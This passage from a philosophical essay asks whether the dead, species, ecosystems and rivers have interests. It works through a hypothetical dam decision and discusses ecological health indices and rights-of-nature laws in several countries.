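This objection counts heavily against the view that everyone with an affected interest should have an equal vote, but much less against putting the dead on a stakeholder list, which requires only that the council take their interests into account. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen think that animals shouldn't vote but that voters shouldn't ignore their interests, and they allow that the same may be true of the dead. American law already treats the dead somewhat like this. According to Smolensky's *Rights of the Dead*, the dead can't vote and their executors can't sue for libel, but most bequests and burial requests are valid even when the living would prefer something else.

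Supporters of the principle could also keep the vote but limit its weight. If a vote counts for more when the voter has more at stake, as Angell and Huseby propose, the landowner would have some say over his meadow and hardly any over the next election. Supporters could also exclude some wishes altogether. Lam mentions a park that a donor left for white people only. The council could disregard that condition for the same kind of moral reason that leads Arrhenius to disregard a man's disgust at his neighbour's reading.

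### How long an interest lasts

Feinberg wrote that even interests that survive their owner "are not immortal". In 1974 he thought that people owed it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell damaging lies about them to their contemporaries. But he didn't expect the law to protect Julius Caesar from defamation, because that might hamper historians. He thought we should still avoid malicious lies about Nero, mostly for the sake of people who want to know the truth about the past.

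This is a sensible limit, but Pitcher's account doesn't explain it. If the flood harms the landowner because it defeats a wish he once had, it would harm him just as much if he had died two thousand years ago. Feinberg's point about historians gives a reason why Caesar's interest should be outweighed, but doesn't show that it has expired. The better reasons for a time limit are practical. Old instructions become less suited to the world as it changes, and the number of dead people keeps growing.

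In the seventeenth century, English judges limited how long the wishes of the dead could control property. As Lam describes it, the Rule against Perpetuities came to allow this control for the lifetimes of people already living plus 21 years, or about a century in practice. Several places have since abandoned it, including Delaware, which repealed it in 1995 for everything except real estate.

If the dead had equal votes, a time limit alone wouldn't keep them from outvoting the living. Suppose the village has always had 300 people, who live to 75 on average, so about four die each year. After a thousand years, 4,000 dead villagers could outvote the 300 living ones. With a limit of a hundred years, there would be 400 dead voters, still a majority. To avoid this, the village would also have to give the dead less weight, or give them consideration without votes.

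The council could give the loss of the landowner's meadow a little weight and still build the dam, perhaps using the compensation to buy another meadow for the trust. If Pitcher is right, the landowner belongs on the list even though he is no longer sentient and no longer exists. A sentientist can accept this by counting the interests of any being that is or once was sentient. This adds few dead animals, because a trout presumably has no wishes about what happens after it dies. It doesn't add the river, which has never been sentient. The landowner's interest in the meadow doesn't give the meadow an interest of its own, and the river wouldn't have gained one if he had left money to protect it.

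## Can a species or an ecosystem have interests of its own?

The valley's mussel species lives only in this river. Suppose 10,000 are alive today. They need running water, so the reservoir would kill all of them if nobody stepped in. Biologists offer to take 200 into tanks and breed from them until there are 10,000 again, but the other 9,800 would die.

People who defend endangered species often make three claims at once, and the claims give different verdicts on the tanks:

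- *The species is valuable.* The world would be poorer without it.
- *The mussels have interests.* Dying is bad for each mussel that dies.
- *The species has an interest of its own*, which isn't the sum of what the individual mussels have at stake.

The interests of the mussels could conflict with those of the species under another plan. Many freshwater mussels begin life attached to a fish. Suppose these need trout, and the council moves all 10,000 to a mill channel with clean running water but no trout. They would live there for decades without producing any young.

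| | The 10,000 mussels | The species |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 9,800 die | survives |
| Mill channel | all live out their lives | dies out |

If only the individual mussels have interests, the mill channel seems better, although none of them will breed there. If the species has an interest in surviving, the tanks are better for it. Someone who thinks that interests require sentience and that mussels feel nothing would say neither plan harms anyone.

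Someone could also prefer the tanks just because the species is valuable, as a librarian might save one copy of every book from a fire without thinking that this was good for the books. Newman, who criticises a statement that ecosystems have intrinsic value, argues that only a strong, objective kind of value could give everyone, whatever their attitudes, a duty to protect ecosystems. But even if an ecosystem had that kind of value, it wouldn't follow that it had anything at stake.

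Protecting a species or an ecosystem can conflict with protecting the individual animals in it. Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, describes feral pigs destroying the Hawaiian rainforest and rabbits driving Australian plants to extinction. Environmentalists want to hunt the pigs and infect the rabbits with a virus. Defenders of animal rights reply that the animals have a claim to live and the plants have no competing claim. Anderson thinks that both sides have noticed something of real value, but that neither has a principle that accounts for all of it. One can describe the dispute as a conflict between the pigs' interests and the forest's value without supposing that the forest has interests.

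### A collection or an individual

Feinberg thought that individual elephants can have interests but that the elephant species can't, because a collection as such has no beliefs or desires. A species also lacks the rules and officers of an institution, since it is just a group of organisms that share some important traits. He did think we have a duty to protect threatened species, but he thought we owe it to future human beings, because we are temporary caretakers of the planet.

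A biocentrist won't be persuaded by the requirement of beliefs and desires, because it also excludes the willow. Feinberg's assumption that a species is a collection is also open to question. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a particular thing with a place and a history. Gold is different, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. If the valley's mussels died out and identical creatures later evolved on another planet, the new creatures wouldn't belong to the same species, because they wouldn't be descended from it. On this view, the mussels are parts of their species, much as cells are parts of a mussel.

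Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, argues that we owe something to species directly. He describes a species as a form of life that passes through its members, and suggests that it "defends itself" against extinction by reproducing. Killing one rhododendron ends a life of a few years, and another plant takes its place, but what Rolston calls "superkilling", wiping out a whole species of rhododendron, ends a lineage that took millions of years to develop.

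The philosopher Lawrence Johnson goes further. Johnson (1983), in *Humanity, Holism, and Environmental Ethics*, claims that the human race has interests that aren't just the combined interests of individual people. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, reconstruct the argument he later gave, which goes roughly like this:

1. A species is an individual, not a collection.
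2. It is also a living thing, meaning an ongoing process that organises and maintains itself.
3. A living thing has an interest in whatever helps it to function coherently and effectively as the thing it is.
4. So a species has interests, and they aren't simply the interests of its members added together.

Johnson hoped this would explain why we should care about the distant future. By Parfit's reasoning, our choices can't make most people who will live then worse off, since those people would not exist if we had chosen differently. But humanity already exists, and we can affect what becomes of it. Sandler and Crane reply that caring about a whole doesn't require caring about each of its future parts. You can care about a friend without caring about the particular cells that will make up her body in ten years.

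They accept step 1, but point out that rocks, pretzels and Styrofoam cups are individuals too. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 2, which is doubtful. A mussel dies if you cut it in half, but the species survives if you divide the mussels between two tanks. An organism's genes limit the states it can be in, whereas a species can evolve in indefinitely many directions. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* adds that individual organisms perform vital functions, and that a species is a life process only metaphorically.

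Sandler and Crane don't think redefining "living" would help. If we defined the word broadly enough to cover species, it would be much less plausible that everything living has interests.

### What would be good for a species?

Sandler and Crane ask what interests a species would have, if it had any. The question is hard to answer. It can't simply be good for a species to stay as it is, because a species that never changed would probably die out when its surroundings changed.

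In 1991, Johnson suggested several interests a species might have, including persisting, having as many living descendants as possible, keeping its genetic diversity, and fulfilling its nature in its individual members. Sandler and Crane think that the idea of fulfilling its nature confuses a species with its members. Running with its pack may be good for a wolf, but the species itself doesn't run or have a pack. They conclude that if a species has interests, the best candidates are lasting a long time, having a large population and being able to adapt.

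By these standards, the tanks would have mixed results. The population could return to 10,000, and the species might last for as long as somebody paid for the tanks. But breeding from 200 mussels would probably lose some genetic variety, and after enough generations the mussels might be suited only to tanks. Rolston objects to relying on zoos for a similar reason, saying that they "amputate the species from its habitat". It isn't clear how the council should weigh a large population against a loss of adaptability.

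These standards have a more basic problem. A chain letter can do well on all three by circulating for a century in millions of copies and changing as people rewrite it, but hardly anyone would say that this was good *for* the chain letter. A defender of species can reply that a species consists of living things and a chain letter doesn't, but that takes us back to whether a species is alive in a sense that gives it interests.

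Rolston says that endangered species have a welfare of their own, but he thinks we have no duty to save a species that is dying out naturally, because natural extinction usually makes room for other species. Since a species loses the same amount whether its extinction is natural or caused by humans, he seems to care less about that loss than about the process that produces species, which he says we ought to preserve. One could accept that this process is valuable without believing that species have interests.

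Even a species with interests might not matter morally for its own sake. Sandler and Crane note that Johnson's argument doesn't depend on anything special about human beings, so if it works for humanity, it works equally well for the bacterium *E. coli*.

### Organism, heap or community

Early ecologists disagreed about whether a group of plants living together was anything more than the individual plants. Frederic Clements called such a group "a complex organism". Henry Gleason replied that it was "merely the fortuitous juxtaposition of plants". Rolston (1987) observes in *Duties to Ecosystems* that we could plausibly have duties to an ecosystem if Clements was right, but not if Gleason was.

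The conservationist Aldo Leopold took a position between them. He called an ecosystem a community, and in 1949 he proposed judging acts by whether they help keep that community whole, stable and beautiful. This is the central principle of his *land ethic*.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott reads Leopold as relying on a theory of moral feelings like those of David Hume and Adam Smith. On this reading, feelings such as sympathy and loyalty evolved because they helped communities stay together. People can feel them towards a community as well as its members, and we learn from ecology that our community includes soil, water, plants and animals. Callicott's chapter *How ecological collectives are morally considerable* contrasts this with theories that require a thing to have some essential property in order to matter morally. He thinks a theory of moral feelings can include ecosystems in a way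 that those theories can't.

This explains how somebody could care about the valley as a patriot cares about a country, but it doesn't show that anything is good or bad for the valley. Sailors have felt loyal to ships, and a ship no more has interests than the old stone bridge does. So Callicott's view may give the council a reason to protect the ecosystem, but that reason doesn't depend on the ecosystem having interests.

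A better argument for such interests would extend Johnson's reasoning about species to ecosystems. After a flood scours a riverbed, algae return first, then insects, then fish, until the river looks much as it did before. This recovery resembles healing. OpenMind reports that two philosophers, De La Plante and Odenbaugh, found support in theoretical ecology for the idea that ecosystems organise themselves towards greater complexity and stability. If so, an ecosystem might be goal-directed, as a willow seems to be.

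### Goals and by-products

The philosopher Harley Cahen objected in 1988 that a system can tend towards some state without having it as a goal. Algae grow on bare stone because there is light there, insects come for the algae, and trout come for the insects. The river recovers as a result, but none of this happens in order to make it recover. Similarly, many people taking the shortest way across a field wear a path into the grass without trying to make one. Cahen thought that goals could give rise to interests but by-products couldn't.

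He therefore needed a test for telling goals from by-products. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, explains that biocentrists such as Varner have relied on the philosopher Larry Wright's selected-effect account of functions. The test is whether a trait is there *because* it produces the effect.

In the river, the trait would be the variety of species and the effect would be recovery from floods. The variety may well help the river to recover, because if there are many kinds of algae, some will probably survive any flood. But the variety seems to exist because each species found a way to live in the river, and they could have lived there even if the variety had never helped the river to recover.

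An ecosystem could pass the test if natural selection acted on whole communities. Hundreds of rock pools, for example, might each contain a different mixture of microbes, algae and insects. Some mixtures might retain nutrients well enough to survive a drought. When the rain returned, their pools would overflow and fill the empty ones with the same mixture. After many droughts, most pools would contain mixtures that retain nutrients, and they would retain them *because* doing so had helped earlier mixtures survive and spread. Retaining nutrients would then be a function of the whole mixture.

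Cahen allowed that selection between communities would make a difference to whether ecosystems had goals. But he thought mainstream evolutionary theory explained ecosystems through selection on individuals, and so gave no support to the idea. The story about the pools is especially hard to apply to the valley, which doesn't produce new valleys that resemble it.

A weaker kind of selection doesn't require offspring. Unstable combinations of species tend to lose members until a stable combination remains, so the ecosystems we find are often fairly stable, and their stability helps explain why they still exist. But this doesn't show that lasting is an ecosystem's goal. Hardness also explains why some boulders survive in a riverbed while softer ones wear away, and nobody thinks boulders have the goal of lasting.

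*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* notes that many philosophers of ecology doubt whether functions of this sort extend to ecosystems. Roberta Millstein, building on Leopold, replies by appealing to *coevolution*, in which species adapt to one another. Rolston's example is an alga that lives in the eggs of the spotted salamander, where it feeds on the embryo's waste and supplies the embryo with oxygen. If each species has some of its traits partly because they help the other, Gleason was wrong to think that species live together merely by chance. But while the salamander and the alga benefit, the example doesn't show that the pond does.

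McShane attacks Cahen's kind of argument from another direction. It assumes that there is one kind of thing on which natural selection acts, and that organisms are of this kind and ecosystems aren't. Philosophers of biology now distinguish several roles in evolution, and none of them gives that result:

| If the things with interests are those that... | ...then these have interests |
|---|---|
| make copies of themselves | genes |
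| interact directly with their surroundings | organisms, but also groups and perhaps ecosystems |
| accumulate adaptations over time | species, or perhaps genes |

She also thinks a thing's evolutionary past is a poor guide to what is good for it now. If the climate changes quickly enough, behaviour that helped an animal's ancestors may kill the animal. Individuals are also hard to separate from wholes, since about 10,000 species of bacteria live in the human body, and medical researchers increasingly study the body as an ecosystem.

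These criticisms seriously weaken the argument that organisms have interests and ecosystems don't. But McShane says that they only remove an obstacle to the view that ecosystems have interests. Anyone who holds that view still has to say what those interests are, and give a reason to think that we aren't just projecting our own onto the ecosystem. The river's tendency to recover isn't enough to supply that reason, so Cahen's distinction remains useful.

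Rolston would reject the demand for a goal. He agrees that a forest has no genome, no brain and no goal, but thinks it is a mistake to expect these in a community. Languages and markets are orderly although nobody directs them. He argues that a level of organisation is real if it shapes its own parts, as a forest shapes the bodies and behaviour of its foxes. Justus (2014), in *Methodological Individualism in Ecology*, defends models that begin with individual organisms and gives a more modest account of what emerges in the whole.

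Rolston has a good reply to people who think ecosystems are fictions, but even if he is right, he would need a further argument to show that things can go well or badly for ecosystems. A traffic jam is also real and shapes the behaviour of the drivers in it. It can last for hours and be hard to break up, but breaking it up isn't bad for the jam.

### Where does the ecosystem end?

The council can't tell whether the dam would be bad for the ecosystem without knowing what the ecosystem includes. An ecologist who studies riverbed insects might draw the line at the banks, while one who studies foxes might include the woods. The trout swim up from the sea, so somebody could include part of the coast. The dam destroys the ecosystem if it is the stretch of running water on the valley floor, but if it is everything that drains into the river, the dam replaces one part of it with a lake, where pike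 and ducks may do well.

In *Mary Warnock's Challenges to Rights of Nature*, Baard raises a problem for the idea that ecosystems have interests. Observers partly decide where an ecosystem begins and ends, and chance events strongly influence what it contains. We can tell that a willow is doing badly by comparing it with other willows, but it is much harder to say what type of ecosystem a valley belongs to and what a flourishing one would be like, because a different flood or a different species arriving early might have produced another mixture of species. Ecologists used to answer that ecosystems tend towards a balance, but Baard says that equilibrium is the exception.

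Baard doesn't think the boundaries are completely arbitrary, since ecologists have useful concepts for drawing them. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* also accepts that species depend on one another and that ecosystems aren't mere jumbles. Rolston adds that a thing can have fuzzy edges and still be real. That is true of a mountain. But fuzzy edges matter more when we ask what is good for something, because where we draw the boundary may determine whether the dam is a disaster or a modest change.

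An ecosystem's boundaries in time are just as hard to draw. Mark Sagoff, in a critique of theoretical ecology discussed in *Environmental Ethics*, complains that ecologists have no criterion for deciding whether an ecosystem is still the same one. The dam would turn a river full of trout into a lake full of pike. If the lake is the same ecosystem in a new condition, we can ask whether it is better or worse off. If it is a new ecosystem, the old one is gone, and the lake's health doesn't make up for anything the old one lost.

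People also get used to damaged ecosystems. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, even if those stocks had already shrunk. Baard suggests long-term studies could reduce this problem. In the valley, the studies would have to go back to a date before the old weir was built, and the council would still need a reason for choosing that date over an earlier one.

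A river is easier to delimit than an ecosystem. It has a source, a mouth, banks and usually a name, and Baard mentions the Thames and New Zealand's Whanganui as examples. People may still have to decide whether to include tributaries, the flood plain and groundwater, and the banks move. But they can usually agree on which river they are discussing, and it can remain the same river while its fish and plants change. The valley's river would be a candidate for the stakeholder list even if nobody could say exactly where its ecosystem ended.

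Clear edges aren't enough to give a thing interests, though, since a boulder has clear edges and no interests. The philosopher Mary Warnock, whom Baard defends on this point, thought that rivers do have interests, because "what is good for" a thing is whatever makes it a good specimen of its kind. After people cleaned up the Thames, she wrote that it showed the excellences of a river, "being clean, strong flowing, and a suitable home for fish". But being a suitable home is good for the fish, and a naturally slow, muddy river isn't obviously defective. Warnock's standard is also perfectionist, so a sentientist would reply, as Cochrane does about plants, that being a good river doesn't make anything good *for* the river. Someone who thinks that water is good for a willow because it makes the willow flourish can't dismiss Warnock so easily, but could still object that a willow's parts work to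 keep it alive, while a river's parts mostly just flow downhill.

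## Does ecosystem health measure an ecosystem's interests?

Ecologists routinely grade rivers, lakes and forests as healthy or degraded, sometimes with numerical scores. McShane asked people who think ecosystems have interests to say what those interests are without just projecting our own, and these grades seem to do that. If a river's score showed how well things were going for the river, the council could estimate how much the dam would harm it.

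### A healthy farm with little integrity

*Ecological health* is continued good functioning. A healthy ecosystem stays productive, keeps its parts working together and recovers from droughts and floods. *Ecological integrity* is closeness to an undisturbed state. In *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same* (1996), the ecologist James Karr defines its biological part as the capacity to support the full range of species and processes expected in a region's natural habitat.

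Suppose a family farms some land beyond the hills. They rotate their crops, keep their hedges and build up the soil, and the stream leaves the farm as clean as it arrived. An oak forest stood there a thousand years ago, and hardly any of its species remain. Karr thinks that integrity can't be the goal on cropland but that health can. Healthy land use, for him, doesn't spoil the site for future use and doesn't damage other places. The family's farm passes both tests, so it is healthy although it has very little integrity. (It is also unusual, since Karr thinks most modern farming is unsustainable by these tests.)

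The forest's return would be good for this ecosystem by the standard of integrity, but by the standard of health, the farm doesn't need the change, which would end something that works well. So anyone who uses these standards to determine an ecosystem's interests has to choose between them or find a way to weigh them.

### Counting fish

Karr had proposed the Index of Biotic Integrity in *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981). Protecting the "integrity" of water was already a goal of American law, but regulators mostly relied on chemical tests, which miss altered flows and ruined habitat. Karr thought that the fish in a stream would reflect these problems as well as chemical pollution.

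A biologist catches a representative sample of the fish and grades it on 12 metrics. Seven concern the mix of species, including whether any are *intolerant* (among the first to decline when people disturb a stream). The other five concern how many fish there are, what they eat, and how many have tumours, damaged fins or other signs of disease. Each metric earns 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on how the sample compares with what the biologist would expect there without human influence. The total runs from 12 to 60, except that a stretch with no fish scores 0. Karr suggested that 57 or more was excellent and 23 or less very poor, but he called the point values arbitrary and the class boundaries tentative.

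He compared two small streams in the same part of Indiana. One ran through a wood in a natural channel, and the other through intensively managed farmland:

| Metric | Farmland stream | Woodland stream |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 6 (3 points) | 9 (5 points) |
| Number of fish | 63 (3 points) | 122 (5 points) |
| Species of darter | 0 (1 point) | 1 (3 points) |
| Species of sucker | 0 (1 point) | 1 (3 points) |
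| Share of omnivores | 57% (1 point) | 16% (5 points) |
| The other seven metrics together | 23 points | 23 points |
| **Total** | **32 (poor)** | **44 (fair)** |

Darters and suckers are groups of fish that include several sensitive species. Omnivores lower a stream's score because they become dominant when the supply of insects and other small prey gets worse. Jordan Creek, a stream in Illinois, scored 58, while repeated samples from a ship canal in Chicago contained no fish.

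The baseline is an expert's estimate of what would live in the stream if people had left it alone, so the biologist doesn't need an untouched stream for comparison. This makes the index usable almost anywhere, including the many parts of North America where, Karr wrote, it is difficult or impossible to find a site with an excellent fish community. But two biologists with different expectations could give the same stream different scores.

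Karr recommended the index partly because a balanced community of fish is a sign that water is fit for human uses, such as water supply and recreation. He didn't offer it as a measure of what is good for a stream. Only the disease metric directly measures how anything is faring, and it concerns individual fish. A high score doesn't mean that all the fish are doing well, because the large predators that raise the score eat smaller fish.

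### Vigour, organisation and resilience

Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, rejects past states as a standard and measures how well an ecosystem functions now. His index is

H = V × O × R

- *Vigour* (V) is how active the system is, measured for example by how much plant matter it produces in a year. It has no fixed upper limit.
- *Organisation* (O) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the diversity of species and the connections between them.
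- *Resilience* (R) also runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how much stress the system can take without flipping into a different state, and how quickly it recovers.

Organisation is harder to measure than vigour. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, recommend average mutual information, which is roughly how much we learn about where food or energy is going by knowing where it came from. Suppose two kinds of insect supply equal amounts of food to two kinds of fish. If each kind of fish eats only one kind of insect, we can tell which fish ate an insect by knowing its kind, and the measure is 1 bit. If both kinds of fish eat both insects equally, knowing the kind of insect doesn't help us predict which fish ate it, and the measure is 0.

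A food web of specialists is more organised but also more fragile, because a fish with only one kind of prey starves when that prey runs out. Costanza and Mageau think a healthy system balances organisation and resilience, and that the right balance differs from place to place. An estuary, where conditions change a lot, needs more resilience than the open ocean.

Multiplying the three components can produce odd results. Suppose fertiliser washes into a clear lake and feeds a bloom of algae. The numbers here are invented:

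| | Vigour | Organisation | Resilience | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lake | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Polluted lake | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Polluted lake, with the algal growth counted as vigour 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The results in the first two rows are what most people would expect. Costanza says that this kind of pollution is unhealthy because it "usually" reduces organisation and resilience by enough to outweigh the extra growth. But with organisation and resilience at 0.5 and 0.6, the polluted lake scores as healthier than the clear one if its vigour is above about 2.13. The encyclopedia article *Ecosystem health* quotes the ecologist Glenn Suter's general complaint that changes in one component of such an index can eclipse changes in the others.

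We could repair the formula by capping vigour or by treating rapid growth in lakes as a bad sign. *Ecosystem Health: More than a Metaphor?* (Rapport 1995) counts rising productivity as a symptom of distress in lakes and rivers, and falling productivity as a symptom on land. The repair is sensible, but we must already know which kinds of growth are bad for a lake to make it, so we can't have learned this from the formula.

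Costanza and Mageau have another explanation, which is that the pollution is unhealthy because it cuts short the life of the clear lake and begins the life of a murky one. This fits the example, but a family who replanted the oak forest would also cut short the life of a healthy farm, and hardly anyone would call that a disease.

They also tried a related measure on six estuaries. The relatively pristine Kromme came out healthier than the Swartkops, which receives a lot of agricultural and industrial pollution. This is encouraging, although they already knew about the pollution and used it to explain the result. The comparison shows that the measure can agree with expert judgement, but not that the judgement is right.

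### Choosing a reference state

Suter argued in a 1993 paper that ecosystems aren't organisms and so don't have the properties of organisms, including health. Twenty years later, Soderlund (2013) reported in *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor*, a post on a US Environmental Protection Agency blog, that Suter had recently watched members of a review panel disagree about the paper.

Costanza replies that ecosystems and organisms are both complex living systems and share many properties. Rapport adds that nobody has to take the metaphor literally. If an ecosystem is integrated enough to break down under stress, methods from medicine, such as looking for early warning signs, can help people manage it. This seems a good defence of the methods, but they would also work for an engineer inspecting the old stone bridge, which has nothing at stake.

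It is harder to say which state of an ecosystem counts as healthy or intact. *Is ecosystem health a useful metaphor in science* (2017) compares a swamp with a rice paddy and argues that either is healthy only relative to someone's values or policy goals. There is no obvious natural baseline, either. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* quotes a scientific review according to which few, if any, of today's ecological communities on land existed in their present form 10,000 years ago.

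Costanza gives an example from Australia. On one account, the first people to arrive there wiped out many large plant-eating animals, and in many areas a dense woodland that didn't burn gave way to an open one that they burned almost every year. The open woodland then lasted for 10,000 years. Someone who wants to restore the land to its state before human disturbance would have to choose the dense woodland, which nobody has seen for millennia, because people made the open one.

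*Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* concludes that ecosystems change too much to have integrity, and look like wholes only because human lives are short. On this view, people who talk about integrity usually care about diversity, complexity or a landscape they love, and should say so. *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable* (2022) answers that four decades of work on the concept have produced effective ways of monitoring nature. The title of Marris and Rohwer's rejoinder (2022) begins *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful* and goes on to deny that this makes integrity real or morally valuable.

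Marris and Rohwer seem right that usefulness doesn't establish value, but they may be too quick to deny that integrity is real. Angermeier and Karr (1994), in *Biological Integrity Versus Biological Diversity As Policy Directives*, concede that the boundaries of communities and ecosystems are often arbitrary and that their parts are often loosely connected. They still think such systems aren't random collections, and that ecologists can define some of them objectively, such as the living things of the Chesapeake Bay basin. If they are right, being close to what we would expect without people can be a real property of a river, whether or not it is a good one.

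Legislators can avoid searching for an ecosystem's natural state by picking a date as the baseline. The European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation, adopted in 2024, sets each country's index of common farmland birds at 100 for 1 September 2025. Countries where these birds have declined most must take measures aimed at raising the index to 110 by 2030 and 130 by 2050. For other countries, the targets are 105 and 115. Anyone can check progress against this baseline. But nobody thinks farmland was in its proper condition on that day, and a country could meet its target with far fewer birds than it had a few generations ago.

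### Values in medicine

Defenders of ecosystem health admit that the concept involves values but reply that human health does too. Rapport points out that doctors have fewer firm norms than people suppose, since heart rate and blood pressure vary a lot between healthy people and within the same person. Medicine looks objective partly because people largely agree about what they want from their bodies. Once a society has decided what it wants from a forest, scientists can measure whether the forest is getting closer to that goal. Rapport doesn't think a society can call just any state healthy, because a healthy ecosystem must also be able to maintain and repair itself.

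In *Ecosystem Health: Some Preventive Medicine*, Jamieson (1995) uses the same comparison to argue for caution. German doctors treat low blood pressure as a medical condition, while American doctors consider it a sign of health. If even human health is partly a matter of culture, environmentalists can't make their goals objective by describing them in terms of health. Jamieson also doubts that people agree enough about ecosystems, since people from green, rainy places often find deserts dead and ugly, and people from deserts may find a lot of greenery just as unpleasant.

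Values can guide a measurement without making it a matter of taste. Davis (2024), in a doctoral thesis on conservation science, defends this view by distinguishing values from preferences. But people may overlook the values once they have a number. Gillette and colleagues (2021) discuss Shell's proposal to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy from the North Sea, in the deep Atlantic. Two scientists argued in *Nature* that the metals in it might benefit the local ecosystem, because hot springs on the ocean floor also release metals. Their argument depends on a judgement about what is good for the seabed, even though it sounds like a finding.

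McShane makes this judgement explicit. As Gillette and colleagues report, she defines an ecosystem's health as maintaining the structure and functions that are good for it. We find out what these are by asking what someone who cared about the ecosystem would want for its own sake. She adds that what is good for an ecosystem depends on how we define it. If the valley's mussels are part of what defines the ecosystem, losing them threatens its existence. If the ecosystem is a pattern of energy flow, it loses nothing as long as another animal takes over the mussels' role.

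### From a score to an interest

Suppose ecologists agreed on a baseline and calculated that the dam would reduce the river's score from 52 to 30. Someone might then argue:

1. The dam would lower the river's score.
2. A lower score is worse for the river.
3. So the dam would be worse for the river.

Ecologists can establish step 1, but not step 2, by studying fish, algae and food webs. In medicine, high blood pressure matters because it can lead to strokes, and we already know that a stroke is bad for the patient. We have no such independent knowledge of what is bad for a river. Costanza's index also applies to economies, with national output as the measure of vigour. A country's economy could score well even if nothing is good for the economy itself, as distinct from the people in it.

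Even if Suter is wrong and ecosystems literally have health, step 2 doesn't follow. Dussault argued that a willow can have health without having a welfare, and the same could be true of a river.

Jamieson rejects step 2 because ecosystems can't mind being diseased. When a friend is ill, we can distinguish a state that she dislikes from one that we dislike. When loggers clear a forest, the only dislikes are ours, and calling the forest unhealthy adds little to them. A biocentrist will answer that a willow doesn't mind drowning either. Jamieson replies that most people are less moved by disease in plants than in animals, which is true but doesn't show that disease isn't bad for a plant. His better reply is that an ecosystem may not be unified enough to be ill. That depends on whether ecosystems have a good of their own, and a health index can't show whether they do.

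If we define health as McShane does, it follows that worse health is worse for the river. But we would then have no reason to believe that a count of fish, or a product of vigour, organisation and resilience, measures health in her sense unless we already knew what is good for a river. The council can make better use of the score when considering the trout, because it already has some idea of what is bad for a fish.

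## What interests does the law say a river has?

Legislators and judges in several countries have given rivers rights, although a health score can't show that a river has interests. *Rights of nature* refers to laws and proposals that give rights to rivers, ecosystems or nature as a whole. Some make a river a *legal person*, meaning it can own property, sue and be sued, with people acting in its name.

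Legal personhood doesn't show that a river has interests either. The power company that wants the dam is also a legal person, and Feinberg thought a company's interests were only those of its members. But a law about a river usually states what it protects. We can then ask whether each protected thing is good for the river, for the creatures in it, or for the people who live beside it.

### What the texts protect

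- **Ecuador, 2008.** As the *Extract from the Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* (2014) shows, the constitution gives rights to nature, or Pacha Mama, and not to any particular river. Nature has a right to have people respect its existence, and to keep up and renew its life cycles, its evolutionary processes, and the way it is built and works. It also has a right to restoration.
- **Colombia, 2016.** The Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Judgment T-622/16 (The Atrato River Case)* (2016) answered a claim by Afro-Colombian and Indigenous communities on the Atrato, a river polluted by illegal gold mining. The court held that the river, its basin and its tributaries have rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration.
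- **New Zealand, 2017.** The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017) settled the historical claims of Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people, over the Whanganui River. It recognises the river from the mountains to the sea as "an indivisible and living whole", and makes this whole a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. It doesn't list specific rights, such as a right to flow. Instead it sets out four values and aims to promote the river's "health and well-being".
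- **Spain, 2022.** The law in BOE (2022), Spain's official gazette, covers the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon of 135 square kilometres, and the basin that drains into it. They have rights to exist and evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. According to Rigobello and Dueñas Castrillo (2025), in *Mar Menor Lagoon as a Subject of Rights*, this was the first law in Europe to recognise rights of a natural entity.
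- **The *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Rivers*.** This isn't a law. Two campaign groups, Earth Law Center and International Rivers, convened the *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Rivers* (2021), which proposes seven rights for every river. They are rights to flow, to perform essential functions in its ecosystem, to be free from pollution, to exchange water with sustainable aquifers, to have native biodiversity, to regenerate and be restored, and to stay connected along its length and with the land on either side.

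Most of these protections fall under five headings:

| | Ecuador | Colombia | New Zealand | Spain | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | not named | not named | among the river's values | not named | yes, in natural patterns |
| Freedom from pollution | only through limits on destructive activities | protection, with an order to clean up the river | not named | protection from harmful activities | yes |
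| Ecological function | life cycles, structure, functions, evolution | conservation and maintenance | sustaining life in the river | natural evolution and conservation | functions, aquifers, biodiversity, connections |
| Restoration | yes | yes | not named | yes | yes |
| Relationship with a people | people's right to benefit from nature | communities' biocultural rights | central | biocultural rights, in the preamble | an Indigenous guardian for some rivers |

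*Biocultural rights* are the rights of communities to govern their territories and natural resources by their own laws and customs. The Colombian court recognised them because it thought these communities' cultures and their surroundings couldn't be understood separately.

### A stream with nothing living in it

To see whom each protection benefits, imagine a stream on a planet where nothing has ever lived and nobody will ever visit.

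Mercury leaching into this stream does not seem to be bad for the stream itself. In the Atrato, miners use mercury to separate gold from rock, and their pollution threatens the communities' water and food. Freedom from pollution therefore looks like an interest of people and other creatures, even when the law assigns it to the river.

The same is true of most ecological functions. The declaration mentions flooding, moving sediment, recharging groundwater and providing habitat. The lifeless stream can still move sediment, but it's hard to see what the stream gains from this, and a habitat is no use if nothing lives in it. Ecuador's "life cycles" and "evolutionary processes" also describe living things better than they describe water.

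Flow is the best candidate for an interest of the river itself. If somebody dammed the lifeless stream, part of it would stop being a stream, so the dam would threaten its existence. But an icicle stops existing when it melts, and this isn't bad for the icicle. The declaration requires enough water, in a natural pattern, to maintain the health of the river's ecosystem, so it doesn't treat flow as good in itself either.

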